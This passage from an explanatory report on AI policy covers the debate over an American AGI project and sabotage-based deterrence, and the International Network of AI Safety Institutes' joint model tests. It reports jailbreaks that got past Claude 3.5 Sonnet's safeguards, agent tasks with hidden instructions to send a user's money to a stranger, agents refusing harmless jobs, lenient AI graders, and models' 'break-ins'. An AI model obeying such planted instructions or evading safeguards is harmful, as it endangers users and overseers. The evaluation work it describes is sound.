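One reader replied that a plan from 2017 is almost no evidence of China's intentions in 2024, because nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI since then and a government that had recently decided to race might well keep quiet about it. The reader doubted that China was racing yet but thought it might start in response to an American project. They also argued that the technical mistakes mattered little, because someone can confuse the names of products and still be right that AGI would be enormously important.

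The reader was right about the old plan. Lovely had a better argument: a commission set up to study China would have presented evidence of a race if it had any. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because the commissioners received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a secret annex. However, the examples they gave of briefing topics, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance from the air and space, did not include AI.

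Later events partly supported both sides. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose founder had already said that his goal was AGI, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. But the Chinese government's main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. Helberg's claim holds up for some Chinese companies, but he and his colleagues published no evidence that it was true of the Chinese state, which is what a Manhattan Project would have been racing against.

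### Whether a project would provoke China

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, objected to the idea for a different reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argued that an American AGI project would be dangerous even if it was technically sound, because rivals would try to stop it.

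Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that China would have reason to stop such a project. If the United States got far ahead, it might be able to disarm or dominate China, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. China would also have the means to stop it, because a project of this size needs huge data centres that satellites can see and spies can enter. China could begin with espionage, go on to cyberattacks that quietly ruin training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. The three called this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought governments should rely on it to deter any bid for dominance.

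Their warning is more convincing than their alternative. Mutual assured destruction worked partly because each side could see a missile launch and knew what it meant. AI progress is much harder to observe. A rival could not easily tell how close a training run was to producing something decisive, so it might strike too early or too late. Companies can also spread their computing across many sites, which makes sabotage less reliable.

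The argument also applies to AGI built by a private company, because the capability itself would frighten China. Still, a public declaration by Congress that the United States was racing for AGI would have removed any doubt about American intentions.

### What followed

Congress did not set up the project. Its closest step was the defence law of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's job includes studying AGI and how it could affect the armed forces, but not building it.

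On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission is meant to speed up science and does not adopt the plan for an AGI Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers of its national laboratories, the government's scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories in a single platform. A team seeking a better material for fusion reactors, for example, could train a model on decades of laboratory results to propose candidates. Robots would then make and test the candidates, and the team would use the results to improve the model.

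Trump gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The mission could succeed without anyone building AGI. Trump's order also omits both of the commission's measures, a DX rating for AI equipment and a new power to sign multiyear contracts, and it depends on funding from Congress. In July 2025, Congress had set aside $150 million for related work at the department, a small fraction of what the companies were spending. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that agreed to work with the department, but they continued to develop their most capable models themselves. Trump's Super Intelligence Force does not build AI either.

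The USCC moved on to other technologies and other parts of the AI industry. In November 2025 it called for another national race, this time in quantum computing, and asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The report has a full chapter, the first of a planned series, on what the commission calls China's bid to control the AI stack "from Wafer to Weights", meaning everything from the silicon in the chips to the finished models. In the 2024 report, AI had shared a chapter with other emerging technologies. Randall Schriver and Mike Kuiken, who had both voted for the 2024 report, were now the commission's chair and vice chair.

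## The first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

On 20 November, the day after the USCC published its call for an AGI race, scientists and officials from ten governments met in San Francisco to discuss how to test AI models together.

### How the Network began

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared their "shared ambition to develop an international network" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Raimondo said the Commerce Department would help launch the network.

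The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired the network. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not founding members. Kenya had not signed but joined in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

TIME called China's absence notable. China had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park a year earlier, and on the day the San Francisco meeting opened, DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that seemed to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1. But Raimondo had described the project as work with "allies and like-minded partners", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, told the meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". Without China, the Network could agree on good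 tests but could not get the two countries most likely to race to share them.

### What the members agreed

The members adopted a mission statement with four areas of work: research on advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. They qualified each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member promised to share any particular finding (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

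The members also endorsed a statement on risk assessment, which the EU AI Office had coordinated with Britain, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). They agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The most useful of these criteria is "actionable", which means deciding before a test how much risk is tolerable and what to do if a result exceeds that level. For example, a government might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs stronger safeguards before release. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets no such limits, however, and leaves members free to adapt assessments to their own laws.

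Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes used for fraud and AI-generated sexual images of children. NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024) gives the breakdown. South Korea promised the most, $7.2 million over four years. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, set aside $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies fund, added $1 million and the Omidyar Network $250,000. These sums reach $11 million with only one year of the Korean and Australian money, so the full commitment was larger. But USAID's share was for AI work in poorer countries generally, including work on synthetic content. It was also the least secure, since Trump froze foreign aid on his first day in office and his administration closed the agency in July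 2025.

The United States also announced its own task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The US AI Safety Institute chaired it, and the first members came from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The institute's staff knew how to test AI models, but judging a model's advice on a nuclear device requires a weapons scientist and often a security clearance. The agencies would develop tests together and try to provoke dangerous behaviour in models.

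TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its experts give feedback on evaluations by the renamed American centre, which had carried out more than 40 by then, including some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

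### The first joint test

Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes spent October and part of November testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that anyone can download. They used three public tests. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages.

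None of this was dangerous, and leading models already did so well on the first two tests that a high score revealed little. The institutes wanted to know whether three competent teams would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams' results differed at first.

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 F1 score | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
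|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Their scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to the settings for how long the model's answer could be and how the software picked the final answer out of the text. If the software cuts the model off before its last line, or looks for the number in the wrong place, it marks a correct solution as wrong. After Singapore fixed its run, the highest and lowest scores were 1.6 points apart.

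If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 90%, the same Llama model would have been exempt based on Singapore's first run but subject to the law based on the American run.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger and nobody had made a mistake. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

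If the right answer is two words long and the model gives those two plus two unnecessary ones, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. A model can therefore lose marks for wordiness, and a tester can raise its score with better instructions. The Americans spent more time on their prompts and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British did. The right score depends on what the tester wants to know. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is the better guide, because a determined attacker would work on the prompts too. The institutes' remedy was to report a range of scores across different prompts.

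Only the Americans ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the Americans had written the examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help prepare the next test.

School maths questions each have one right answer, so they should be the easiest kind of test to standardise. Tests in which a model uses software tools over dozens of steps have far more settings that testers can disagree about.

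### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The American and British institutes published the results of a more ambitious test on 19 November. Anthropic had given them access to its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October, and each institute ran its own tests in four areas. They compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the results:

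- In biology, the model did about as well as the others on research questions and usually much worse than human experts. With software tools it sometimes beat the experts, for example on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British did not publish their biology results.
- In hacking, the Americans found that it solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best of the other models. The British, using 47 mostly private challenges, found that it solved 36% of those at apprentice level, against 29%.
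- In improving other AI models, it scored 57% on an American scale on which 100% is the best that people had achieved. The next best model scored 48%. On British software engineering tasks the gap was only 66% to 64%.
- Both institutes got past its safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British found that they could do so routinely.

On hacking, the American institute put Claude behind by a single challenge out of 40, while the other institute put it ahead. They used different tasks, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The institutes had also tuned their agent software for Claude, which may have given it an advantage in the comparisons.

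US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested it only briefly, and expected users to find better ways around its safeguards. They had shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, but the decision to release the model was Anthropic's.

### The shadow of the election

The Biden officials hosting the meeting would soon leave office. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Trump had not explained what he disliked about Biden's AI order or what he would do with the US AI Safety Institute, and that his transition team did not answer emails about it. In her speech, Raimondo made a case for safety that Republicans could accept: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation."

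Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, expected the technical work to continue. "There's no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180," she told the AP, pointing out that the two parties' policies already overlapped. The joint test supports her view, because it dealt with technical questions on which the parties have no position, such as how long a model's answer to a maths problem should be. Companies also had an interest in the work. CSIS argued that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten places would be inefficient and often too expensive.

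There were doubts about what the institutes could do even if they survived. CSIS compared them with the American road safety agency, whose crash tests and star ratings led carmakers to compete on safety. But that agency can buy any car from a dealer and test it, and can order a recall. Most of the institutes could do neither, and needed a company's permission to see a model before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the meeting that he supported making tests mandatory, though governments would have to be careful about how. *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that Britain seemed to be moving the other way.

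Funding was another weakness. The $11 million was for research on synthetic content, not for the institutes' tests, and each institute depended on its own government's budget. CSIS also noted that the Seoul statement had set no specific goals, although cooperation would require staff time and possibly money from the members.

### Later joint tests

The Network presented its second joint test in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test. Accounts differ on whether the Americans took part. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list them as participants, but a later academic study includes them.

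*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how the testers gave two models harmful requests in ten languages and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, and in others the request was harmless but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent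 passed a task if it refused the criminal request, or did the harmless one without obeying the hidden instruction.

The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the second exercise, where the models only had to answer questions, the pass rate had reached about 99% in some cases. The drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail without doing anything dangerous, by refusing a harmless job or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools.

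Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One agent was asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a Social Security number. It did so, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A tester cannot tell from this whether the agent would have refused in real life.

Two other models graded the agents' work, and human graders disagreed with them on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient. In one case they classed a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Unreliable AI graders are a serious problem for large-scale testing, which produces far more transcripts than people can read.

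Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in all three exercises and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. Canada is rich, so poverty does not explain this. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger part. The mission statement's promise to increase the capacity of others was meant to help countries run tests on their own, and supplying questions and translations does not teach them to do that.

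### A new name and a new coordinator

The Trump administration kept the United States in the Network but gave up leading it. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the American centre hosted the members in San Diego in early December 2025, where they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

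In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Americans promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and to promote methods that reflect American values. They also credited the centre with founding the Network in November 2024, but called the centre by a name it received from Lutnick seven months later.

West was right that the technical work would continue. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, including that testers should state their purpose in advance, make their tests repeatable and check transcripts for errors. They had not agreed on how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities, or on how to test a whole product rather than just the model inside it (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

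All ten founders were still members in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics the guidance covers, including model settings, scoring rules and common bugs. These had caused the gap on the maths test 20 months earlier.

The members plan to turn to agents next, which the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have made a more urgent subject. Adan and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they had found no joint test published since the one on agents in July 2025.
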